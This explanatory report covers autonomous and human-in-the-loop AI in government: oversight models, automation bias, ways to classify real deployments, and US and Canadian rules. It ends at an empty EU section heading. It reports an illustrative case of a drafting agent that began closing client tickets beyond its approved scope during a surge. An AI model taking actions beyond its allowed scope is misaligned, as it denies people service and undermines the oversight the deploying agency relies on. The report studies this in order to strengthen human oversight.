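# Autonomous and human-in-the-loop AI in government: choosing, overseeing and correcting each

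## What autonomous and human-in-the-loop AI mean in government

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to read forms, answer questions, draft letters and rulings, flag suspicious tax returns and, increasingly, carry out whole transactions. They do this under two main delivery models, or ways of putting an AI system to work. In the human-in-the-loop model, a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. In the autonomous model, outputs and actions take effect without a person approving each one, and people watch the system run or check the results afterwards. The same software can run under either model.

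A warehouse worker who has lost half her shifts might apply online for help with rent and upload her payslips. The agency's AI system extracts her earnings, compares them with the income limit and drafts a decision letter. Up to this point, the process is the same for autonomous and human-in-the-loop AI.

Under the human-in-the-loop model, a caseworker now opens the file, compares the draft letter with the payslips, and approves, changes or rejects the draft. Until then the applicant has no decision and receives no payment. Under the autonomous model, the system records the decision and sends the letter within seconds, and schedules the payment if the claim succeeds, all before any employee has looked at the claim. An employee may have a screen showing how many claims the system granted and refused that day, and a colleague may check fifty finished cases at the end of the month.

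Suppose the system mistakes an applicant's monthly pay for her weekly pay, which puts her far over the income limit. A caseworker has a chance to notice before the refusal goes out. Without a caseworker, the mistake stands until the applicant appeals or an auditor happens to check her file, and her rent falls due in the meantime. US federal policy calls such systems high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

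Semi-autonomous AI completes some steps alone and needs a person's approval for others. For example, an agency might let the system pay clear claims by itself and send every refusal to a caseworker. Real deployments are often harder to classify than this example.

### Content or action, approved or not

Whether a government AI system produces content or takes actions is a separate question from whether a person approves before anything takes effect, though discussions of government AI tend to merge the two.

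Generative AI produces text, images or code in response to a request. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking steps in other systems, such as sending a message, updating a record or making a payment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes generative AI, which may describe what should be done, from agentic AI, which "can attempt to do it".

Definitions of "agentic AI" vary. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reserves the term for systems of several coordinated agents that break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal human supervision. The Canadian guide allows for "one or multiple" agents in its main text but only for multiple agents in its glossary. CNIL, France's data protection authority, concludes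 in *Agentic AI* (2026) that no universally accepted definition exists, and notes that an OECD report of February 2026 found around ten. It is more useful for an official to know what a system can change, and who has to agree first, than to argue over the label.

The two questions together give four combinations, and governments already supply an example of each.

| | A person approves first | No one approves first |
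|---|---|---|
| **The system produces content** | Nevada: AI drafts rulings on unemployment appeals; a referee must sign off | New York City: a chatbot answered business owners' legal questions directly |
| **The system takes actions** | US Internal Revenue Service (pilot): an agent assembles a fraud case; an employee decides it | Ukraine: an agent fills in an income certificate and sends it to the citizen |

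In March 2026, Nevada's employment agency was weeks away from launching an AI tool to draft rulings on unemployment appeals, according to the Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, carried by AP (2026). A referee, who is a state employee, still holds the hearing. The Google-run tool then reviews the evidence and the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which has no force until the referee approves it. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents, but the agency's director said his staff had fixed these faults. The contract requires that nine in ten of the tool's rulings be correct, as judged by state workers. The state wants to do somewhat better, but at the contract rate one draft in ten would be wrong, so the system depends on the referee to catch errors.

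New York City's chatbot also produced only text, and no city employee read its answers before the public did. The city launched it in 2023 to help business owners check the rules. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), when reporters tested it in 2024, it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and did not give the right minimum wage. Content takes effect when someone relies on it, so a shopkeeper could have broken the law by following this advice, even though the bot touched no government record. The city responded by making visitors accept disclaimers before using the bot, which shifted the job of checking to people who had come because they didn't know the answer. The bot stayed online until early 2026.

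In the Internal Revenue Service pilot, by contrast, a person comes in at the end. The tax agency already uses machine-learning models to spot anomalies in returns. Bracken (2026), in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, reports that the new agent is to take over the clerical work that follows: organising the correspondence, reading and summarising what the taxpayer sends in, and building a case for an employee to decide. An agency can also require approval throughout the process. The Government of Canada advises a confirmation step whenever an agent would send, publish, approve, spend or update records, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. An agent set up this way takes actions itself but can do little without a person's approval.

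In Ukraine, a citizen can request an income certificate by typing into the chat on the state's Diia portal. According to *A year of AI-driven transformation*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, the agent fills in the data and sends the document to the person's email and portal account. That description includes no step where an official approves the document. An outsider would want to confirm this, because the description is the government's own and the entry in the OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026) also came from a national contact point. The action is modest, because the document goes to the person who asked for it.

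The stage at which a person must approve an action matters as much as whether approval is required. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In the rent claim, the estimate of the applicant's income is a prediction and the draft refusal is a recommendation. Entering the refusal on her record is the decision, and sending the letter is the execution. An agency could require a person's approval only at execution, say before any payment leaves the account, and sincerely call this human review. But a refusal involves no payment, so every wrongful refusal would go through without a person seeing it.

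### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, works out a response and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, a supervisor watches the rent decisions as they go out and halts the run if refusals suddenly double. With a human over the loop, people set the goals and limits and review overall results, but not single cases. For example, managers fix the income limit and the largest sum the system may pay, then read a monthly report. Autonomous AI covers the last two arrangements.

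Official terms differ a little. In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on agentic AI to its technical standard for government. The addendum reserves "human-in-the-loop" for approving sensitive actions in advance, such as payments, entitlements and mass notifications, so the rent claim would belong there. "On-the-loop" means supervising the system in real time with the power to pause or override it. "Human-out-of-the-loop" means periodic audits and sampling after the system has acted. This is the nearest official match for over-the-loop, though the name could mislead, since people still examine the results.

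Governments also disagree about how much the person in the loop has to see. In the Digital Transformation Agency's definition, a human reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. The Government of Canada asks for someone to review and approve, or correct, "outputs or proposed actions at defined points". The difference matters a lot to the warehouse worker, because a refusal letter based on a misread payslip can look sound, and only a caseworker who opens the payslip will find the error.

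Some of the confusion about "human in the loop" comes from the phrase's history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, it referred to an operator who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it meant a person who had to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, it meant someone whose responses helped to train the model further. The paper's own definition is broad enough to include people who label data. A vendor whose staff labelled the training examples could therefore truthfully promise a human in the loop, even if no one ever looks at a claimant's file. In government, the sense that matters is the one from the weapons debate, in which a person with authority has to approve the action.

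Autonomy also comes in degrees. The Government of Canada sets out four levels, using the job of scheduling a meeting:

1. Assistive: the software suggests times when everyone is free, and a person picks one and sends the invitations.
2. Semi-autonomous: the system proposes a time and drafts the invitation for a person to approve.
3. High autonomy: a person gives a general instruction, such as to set up a meeting with three named colleagues next week. The system schedules it using permissions that the person has delegated, logs its actions and notifies the user.
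4. Adaptive autonomy: the system monitors changes in people's availability, proposes or carries out rescheduling within set constraints, and passes exceptions to a person.

Moving from level 1 to level 2 gives the system more of the preparation, but a person still approves the result. At level 3 the system sends the invitation without that approval and tells the user afterwards. At level 4 it doesn't need an instruction either, because a change in somebody's calendar is enough to start it. For the rent claim, a level 3 system would decide a claim when an applicant files one. A level 4 system would keep checking her income and adjust her payments when it changes, without an application or a request from anyone, which is a much bigger delegation than the calendar example suggests.

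### Oversight, accountability, error correction and automation bias

Mitchell and colleagues define oversight as the ways people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Approving each letter, watching a live feed and auditing last month's cases are all forms of oversight. An agency that gives up case-by-case approval may still have oversight, but not the kind that can stop a particular mistake before it reaches the person affected. Much of Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that a person assigned to oversee a system may lack the time, information or practised skill to do so.

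Accountability means that someone explains the outcome, puts it right and bears the consequences. The accountable owner is the named official who does so for a given system. The Government of Canada holds that accountability rests with the designated human owner even when an agent acts by itself within its permissions, and the Digital Transformation Agency requires Australian agencies to assign human accountability for decisions that result from agentic systems. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, warns that agents disrupt responsibilities tied to fixed workflows, and that the number of parties involved can diffuse accountability. A caseworker who signed a wrongful refusal is an obvious person to ask about it, though not always the fairest one to blame. If nobody signed the refusal, the agency will have to find an owner afterwards unless it named one beforehand.

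Error correction means finding a wrong result and undoing its effects. With a human in the loop, much of this happens before anything takes effect, and one sign of it is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. With autonomous AI, it happens later, through complaints, appeals and the audit sample, a random selection of completed cases that people re-examine to estimate the error rate. Under the Government of Canada's "recoverability" principle for agents, staff should be able to pause or stop an agent and return it quickly to a safe state, and every action should be logged where the agent cannot alter the record. Some effects can't be fully undone. Paying the warehouse worker her benefit arrears, for example, won't give her back a flat she has already lost. In such cases, the Canadian government calls for previews, human approvals and clear ways to correct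 the result.

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Singapore's digital ministry, in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes it as over-trusting an automated system "that has performed reliably in the past", so it affects good systems too. A referee who finds nine drafts in ten correct reasonably learns that agreeing is usually right, and the tenth draft looks like the others. The Nevada Independent reported that Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, raised this worry about the appeals tool. Mitchell and colleagues list two related problems. Anchoring occurs when seeing the machine's answer first pulls a person's own judgement towards it, and approval fatigue occurs when people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they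 approve. Experiments are needed to establish how strong these effects are and what reduces them, but because the effects exist, "a human approves it" is an incomplete description of a safeguard.

### From tools that answer to systems that act

Until recently, most governments could put off fully deciding between autonomous and human-in-the-loop AI, because their AI mostly helped staff who then did the work. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports survey data for 2023 and 2024 from 36 member countries (Germany and the United States did not take part). All but one used AI somewhere in government, and 64% used generative AI, most commonly to support public servants with tasks such as drafting and search. The OECD interprets this pattern as a preference for assisting human work over fully automating processes or decisions.

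That picture is becoming outdated. In September 2026 a new OECD working group on agentic AI in government, made up of officials from several countries, described a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act to achieve goals. The group's first statement, *Governing with agentic AI*, adds that capabilities are developing faster than the governance arrangements around them. This is the shared judgement of people who run digital government, not a count of the agents in use. But Canada, Australia and Singapore have all written guidance specifically for agents, and the Ukrainian and American cases above show governments using or testing them.

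Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted the tools to do the work and report back, provided that the agents had minimal privileges, a sound risk management framework was in place, and the tools and networks were continuously monitored. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop, citing the security threat AI already poses.

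Nevada's figures show why pressure to save more time will fall on human review. Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without AI, and that human review could add ten to thirty minutes. Review would then account for at least two-thirds of the combined time, and the simplest appeals would take longer with the tool than without it.

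An agency that removes the human from the loop has to rely on checks made afterwards, but only 11 of the 36 countries the OECD surveyed audited AI systems after deployment.

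## Working out which model a deployment really uses

Before an agency can audit or restrain an AI system, it has to know which delivery model the system runs under, and the label in the contract or design document is weak evidence of that. For example, British police use a questionnaire called DASH in domestic abuse cases, which was designed to structure a conversation between officer and victim, not to predict anything. But Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that the resulting risk grade determines which victims get coordinated help from several agencies, while those graded standard or medium typically get little or no specialist follow-up. In practice, DASH works as a predictive tool. Agencies should likewise classify AI systems by what happens to real cases.

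### A procedure for classifying each step

Starting from the effects is easiest. A reviewer takes a few dozen finished cases and lists everything that changed for the person concerned, such as a letter, a payment, a new status in a record or a place in a queue. The reviewer then traces each change back to the step that caused it, lists the steps in between, and asks four questions about every step.

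1. What changes before a person sees the output? If nothing does, the step may be human-in-the-loop. If something does, it isn't, whatever the manual says.
2. Who can stop it? Find that person and ask them to show how, because a stop button that nobody on shift has permission to press doesn't count.
3. Does that person have the time, information and authority to disagree?
4. How often do they disagree?

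A step is human-in-the-loop if its output needs a person's approval and that person can realistically withhold it. A step that nobody approves is human-on-the-loop if someone can intervene while it runs, and human-over-the-loop otherwise. The hard case is a step where a person approves every output but lacks the time, information or authority to do anything else.

The third question has to be put to the staff who use the system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives several examples of reviewers who could not really review. In one, a Polish algorithm used between 2014 and 2019 sorted jobseekers into three categories, which set how much support each received. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and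 no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. The rules put a human in the loop, but asking advisers what happened the last time they changed a category might have shown that the system worked differently in practice.

### Quasi-automation and the presumption of automation

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) calls this arrangement quasi-automation, in which people serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated decision-making system". In Canadian parliamentary testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness described it as an automated process plus "three to five seconds" in which somebody looks over the result.

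Wagner offers seven criteria for judging whether human review is meaningful. They include whether the reviewer has enough time, qualifications and support, and access to all the relevant information. They also include whether the system serves the reviewer or the reviewer must adapt to it, and whether the reviewer has agency, meaning the authority to change the decision and a record of regularly doing so.

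The remaining criterion is liability. The more legal blame a reviewer carries, the more Wagner suspects that the employer put her there to absorb it. His example is border police who search passengers flagged by an algorithm. Officers are personally liable for a wrongful search, while the software's developers aren't. Yet officers seem unlikely to ignore a flag, partly because each search also tests whether the algorithm works. Wagner bases some of this on conversations with people who know the system, so it is better as an illustration than as a measurement. He has a firmer figure for time pressure from the EU border agency Frontex, which found that guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller.

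The EDPS says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should treat the system "as if it was operating autonomously". For the rent claim, the agency would plan its limits, monitoring and audits on the assumption that no caseworker will catch a misread payslip, even though one signs every letter. The EDPS does not claim that every recommendation tool makes automated decisions, and it offers no legal interpretation. The law has separate tests for whether a signature is enough.

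The case for the presumption is that wrongly presuming automation, and paying for some unnecessary audits, is much less harmful than wrongly trusting reviewers and sending out errors that no one is looking for. Its weakness is that "rely heavily" has no threshold. If agreement with the system is the measure, a very accurate system will always look rubber-stamped, and a manager could escape the presumption by telling staff to reject a few more drafts. So the presumption works best if an agency can rebut it with evidence.

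### Reading the override rate

According to the EDPS, an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate looks bad on Wagner's last criterion, but careful officers would produce the same rate if the system were right 95% of the time.

The override rate can't show whether a deployment is really autonomous or human-in-the-loop, because it depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch, and how many correct outputs they reject by mistake. Two benefit offices with the same override rate could differ greatly in how many errors their reviewers catch.

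| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts caught | 45 | 50 |
| Correct drafts rejected | 5 | 0 |
| **Override rate** | **5%** | **5%** |
| **Wrong drafts that took effect** | **5** | **150** |

Office A has real human review, but in Office B reviewers accept three out of every four wrong drafts. To find out which office it resembles, an agency needs evidence about the drafts its reviewers accepted.

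The most direct method is an audit in which experienced staff decide a sample of accepted cases afresh, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. The number of wrong drafts they find is an estimate of the bottom row of the table. A second method, which the EDPS suggests auditors consider, is to have reviewers record their own judgement before the system reveals its output. If their recorded answer matches the system's, the agreement reflects their own judgement. If they first differ and then change their answer to match, they are probably deferring to the system, although they may also have learned something from its output.

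Planting errors in the review queue shows what share of them reviewers catch. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threat items into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and records whether the screener spots them. An agency could add 40 deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and block them from reaching real claimants. A reviewer who catches only four is approving drafts without checking them properly, even if she overrides the system as often as a colleague who catches 36. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, because a letter with an absurd income figure tests very little.

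Ordinary logs may also show whether caseworkers opened the payslip, and whether they override the system more often on unusual claims, where it is more likely to be wrong. An override rate that is just as low on the most unusual claims as on the simplest ones suggests that caseworkers are not checking carefully.

### The drafting agent that closed tickets

The Government of Canada's guide to agentic AI gives an illustrative case of why tracing a system's effects works better than reading its design. A service agent drafts replies to clients and routes their cases. Its designers intended it only to draft. During a surge in demand, it begins triggering ticket closures after drafting replies, because certain reply or routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a ticket as resolved unless someone has explicitly prevented this. Some clients get incomplete service, and employees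 have to reopen their cases.

Nominally, this is generative AI with a human in the loop, and the drafting step may well have worked that way. But closing a ticket is an action, and it took effect before anyone saw it, so the agency was unknowingly running an autonomous agent at that step. Searching the ticketing system for closures with no employee's approval attached would have revealed this in minutes. Reading the agent's instructions would not have, because the closure came from a rule in the software it was connected to.

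The Government of Canada also describes a version in which the agency prepared well. The agent runs in draft-only mode and cannot change a ticket's status. An attempted closure pauses it automatically and alerts the team, and staff have a one-click stop and a tested way to reopen tickets. The guide presents this as a success, and it is one compared with the other version. But the surge still leads the agent to trigger closures, and employees still have to reopen the affected cases, so some closures must have taken effect before a person saw them. At that step, the safeguards gave the agency fast human-on-the-loop control rather than the human-in-the-loop control that "draft only" implies.

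The guide defines automation drift as a gradual departure from the approved design or scope. This includes changes in how people use the software, as when staff begin to treat an agent's rankings or summaries as decisions. A classification made at launch can therefore go out of date even if the code stays the same, and a surge in workload is a good reason to classify the deployment again.

### Durham's risk tool

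The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) is harder to classify because the evidence is mixed. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used it to forecast whether people in custody were at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending within two years. The forecast affected who could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme whose successful participants avoided prosecution. According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, people in the moderate band were eligible and people in the high band were not. Fair Trials campaigns for a ban on such tools, but its figure of 12,200 people assessed between 2016 and 2021 comes from a freedom-of-information request.

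The EDPS uses HART as an example of automation bias and says that officers frequently followed the algorithm's recommendation. According to the BBC's *Durham police criticised over 'crude' profiling*, the force said that HART was only one element and that custody sergeants made the final decision.

Some evidence supports the force. Durham required officers to record their own forecast whenever they used HART, and in early results reported by Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, officers and HART agreed only 55.5% of the time. (One of the paper's four authors worked for the force.) Officers chose "moderate" for 61.4% of people and avoided the extremes. Independent guesses would have matched roughly 40 to 45% of the time, given that habit and the spread of HART's forecasts in the Fair Trials figures. The officers were therefore not copying HART's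 forecasts.

Even officers who make their own forecasts may let the model's band decide what happens to a suspect. An officer could privately rate someone as moderate, see HART's "high", and leave that person out of Checkpoint because the band ruled it out. To check whether this happened, a reviewer would need records that set the model's band and the officer's forecast beside what the force then did with the suspect. Fair Trials reports that Durham had not released figures on how many people it diverted or charged after an assessment. Without them, officers' forecasts appear independent, but it remains unproven that their decisions about prosecution were. Under the presumption of automation, an outside reviewer should therefore treat eligibility for Checkpoint as automated until the force shows otherwise.

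HART also shows that disagreement between officers and a model doesn't prove good oversight. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that in the pilot the model was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. They often disagreed, but their accuracy was similar. The researcher who oversaw the study suggested using the forecasts to support officers and to "challenge them when they disagree with the algorithm". If managers did this, each override would become slightly harder for the officer.

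Custody sergeants had no control over how HART balanced its errors. Kent and colleagues explain that its designers built it to overestimate risk more readily than underestimate it, because they thought wrongly restricting a low-risk person did less harm than wrongly releasing a dangerous one. A suspect on the border between risk bands could therefore lose the chance to avoid prosecution. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 according to Thompson, or in 2021 according to Kent and colleagues, citing the resources needed to keep it up to date and within ethical and legal oversight.

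### A chatbot with no reviewer

New York City's MyCity chatbot was clearly autonomous because no city employee checked its answers before users saw them. Among other wrong advice, it told users that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that the city could claim to have approved the bot's content in advance by testing it and choosing the web pages it drew on. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if a landlord doesn't make repairs, and the bot answered no. Reporters then asked it the same question twice and got drastically different replies, so approving one answer did not guarantee what the next would be. The bot also told reporters they could use it for professional business advice, although the page it was on told visitors not to.

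City Hall could have shut the chatbot down on any day. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported that days after the errors became public, the city had chosen to leave it online. Officials improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions it would take, but they did so after journalists had checked its answers, so this was human-over-the-loop oversight at best. The Markup recorded that the city took the bot down in early February 2026, nearly two years after the first reports, with a notice that its "beta test has ended". The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and singled it out as a budget saving of around half a million dollars. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone.

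### One process, several models

Many systems are neither wholly autonomous nor wholly human-in-the-loop, because different steps run under different models. One example is ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa. Under the EU's rules, the system issues the permit automatically if its checks against databases, a watchlist and risk indicators find no match (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). If there is a match, officials in the responsible country decide, so only a person can refuse an application. Norway's immigration directorate divides some residence and citizenship applications the same way.

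The sorting that comes before either outcome is also a step, and the easiest one to leave off the list. From 2015 to 2020 the UK Home Office used a tool that placed visa applicants in three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials decided every case, but the tool's rating determined how closely they scrutinised it. Facing a legal challenge, the Home Office argued that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Yet Palmiotto notes that applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer for an answer.

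The rent claim might come out like this if an agency put the four questions to each step:

| Step | What takes effect before a person sees it | Who can stop it | Model in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate income from payslips | The figure enters the claimant's file | Nobody at the time; auditors check a sample each month | Human-over-the-loop |
| Sort claims into clear and doubtful | The claim's place in the queue and the scrutiny it gets | A supervisor who watches the daily counts | Human-on-the-loop |
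| Grant clear claims | The approval letter and the first payment | The same supervisor, who can halt the run | Human-on-the-loop |
| Refuse doubtful claims | Nothing; the letter waits for a signature | A caseworker with 40 seconds per file and no payslip on screen | Quasi-automated |

If the agency has to enter one label in a public register, the honest choice is the model used at the least supervised step that can seriously harm someone. Here that is autonomous AI, even though a caseworker signs every refusal. Showing her the payslip on screen and giving her five minutes to read it could change the last row to human-in-the-loop without changing the AI.

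## What the law requires of each model

The caseworker in the rent-claim example signs every refusal, but she has 40 seconds per file and no payslip on screen. Whether her signature changes the agency's legal duties depends on where the agency is. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, special rules apply to significant decisions in which no person is meaningfully involved, so a nominal reviewer doesn't exempt an agency from them. Canadian federal departments have most of the same duties with or without a reviewer, but a person must make the final decision when the impact is high. US federal policy requires safeguards for AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, and people disagree about when having a reviewer means the AI no longer counts as one.

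### United States: a principal basis for the decision

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies, sets the rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. The federal personnel agency still treated M-25-21 as the controlling policy in August 2026. It covers the executive branch, except for national security systems. It does not apply to state governments, so it does not cover Nevada's appeals tool.

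Under OMB memo M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health and safety, and access to housing, employment and government services. OMB adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency therefore can't conclude that a use isn't high-impact just because a caseworker is involved. It has to work out how much the decision rests on the AI's output.

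OMB presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact, including ruling on requests for critical federal benefits, deciding whether someone remains eligible, and detecting fraud against government services. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

An agency with a high-impact system must follow seven minimum practices:

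1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real-world outcomes. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can send it queries and study the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk signs it.
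3. Monitor the system in use, with periodic human review where feasible, to detect changes in the AI, its data or its setting.
4. Train the people who operate the system to interpret its output and act on it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
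7. Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

None of these requires a person to approve each output. An agency could let the system refuse rent claims by itself and still comply with M-25-21 if it did everything on the list. (Whether a machine can lawfully exercise an official's power is a separate question of administrative law.) OMB gives an example where waiting for approval would be a mistake, a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm.

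Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. There are two exceptions, one of which is for pilots. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in and out when possible, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable. OMB sets no numerical limit on scale or duration. An agency could run the rent system on real claims in one county for some months before finishing the impact assessment, and a claimant wrongly refused during the pilot would still miss her rent.

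The other way is a waiver, which the chief AI officer can grant for a specific system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary.

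M-25-21 instructs agencies but gives the public no rights. A benefits claimant who discovers that nobody tested the AI system can't use the memorandum to enforce the testing requirement. Her appeal depends on the law governing her benefit.

### The dispute over federal hiring

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, applied the principal-basis test to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. OPM argues that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI-assisted work, her own review justifies the decision. The AI's output is then generally not a principal basis for the decision, and the use is not high-impact.

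OPM accepts that human oversight alone does not exempt an AI use from being classed as high-impact. But it concludes that résumé screening, eligibility checks and candidate summaries are generally not high-impact when an official reviews them in this way, even though OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening.

The AI must cite the documents behind its output, and the official must consult the underlying record and justify the decision from it. If officials in practice approve the output without doing this, the agency must treat the system as high-impact "notwithstanding the nominal review step". The same applies to a rejection if the official's reasons merely restate the AI's. A score also likely counts as a principal basis for the decision if nobody can trace it to the adopted criteria and the applicant's answers, even if a person certifies it.

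In *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee*, OPM complains that agencies had been too cautious and assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that clear instructions were generally a positive step. But he objected that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still escape the minimum practices. He found the treatment of applicant evaluations most striking, since summaries and recommendations will logically have a large effect on who gets the job. He saw the same reasoning in many agencies' existing lists of AI uses.

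M-25-21 supports both sides. OPM relies on a footnote under which AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the decision. But OMB wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. An official might read an applicant's file properly and still be influenced by a summary that left out her best job. OMB also counts risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision, although that passage describes risk in general and does not define high-impact AI.

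OPM's reasoning is also hard to apply in practice, because it lets an agency skip the minimum practices if human review works, but the agency needs something like testing and monitoring to find out whether it does. OPM partly deals with this by making sampling and quality checks a condition for eligibility screening, and its model paperwork commits agencies to reconsider if audits show that the review is failing. But an agency that takes the exemption can still avoid the full impact assessment and the independent reviewer.

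A benefits agency should be cautious about applying the exemption to its own AI, because OPM was writing about hiring. OPM also describes its conclusions as its own views rather than OMB determinations, and it defers to M-25-21 wherever the two conflict. As OPM and Anex-Ries point out, an agency can still use AI that is labeled high-impact.

### Canada: the impact level

Canada's federal rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a binding policy for departments rather than a statute. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive applies when a system makes an administrative decision or helps an officer make one, so having a human reviewer does not exempt a system. The Directive covers, for example, a system that recommends that an officer deny a benefit, or one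 that summarises a client's information for an officer who will determine eligibility.

The Directive also covers sorting applications by complexity if the machine defined the criteria. It does not cover software that applies a clear legal rule without judgement, such as a minimum age of 18. A program that only compared a known income with a fixed limit might therefore be exempt, while one that had to interpret payslips would probably be covered. OMB exempts pilots, but Canada's Directive includes any pilot whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

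Having a human reviewer can affect whether a department may use the system for a given decision. The department must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of the decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system or a person |
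| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and likely reversible | The system or a person |
| III | 51–75% | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | A person must make the final decision |

The last column follows the Directive's 2023 text. The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, so a department should check the current wording. The draft amendments, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the line between Levels II and III. At Levels I and II, staff would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would review its decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". A reviewer with 40 seconds and no payslip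 could hardly do that. Another proposed change would require departments to record overrides and complaints and act on what they learn.

Mitigation measures can move a system that is just above the boundary between two levels into the lower one. The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off its risk score. Suppose the rent system has 92 risk points, or 54% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its risk score drops to 78.2, or 46%. That puts it at Level II, where the department doesn't need a person to make the final decision.

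Lowering the score for good safeguards is defensible because they reduce risk. But a department can earn mitigation points for consultation, data quality and privacy measures, none of which requires a person to check the payslip. The government also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer to any question they can't answer, so a department can get a lower level because it doesn't know enough about a vendor's model. Departments have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can look for both problems.

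### European Union: GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA

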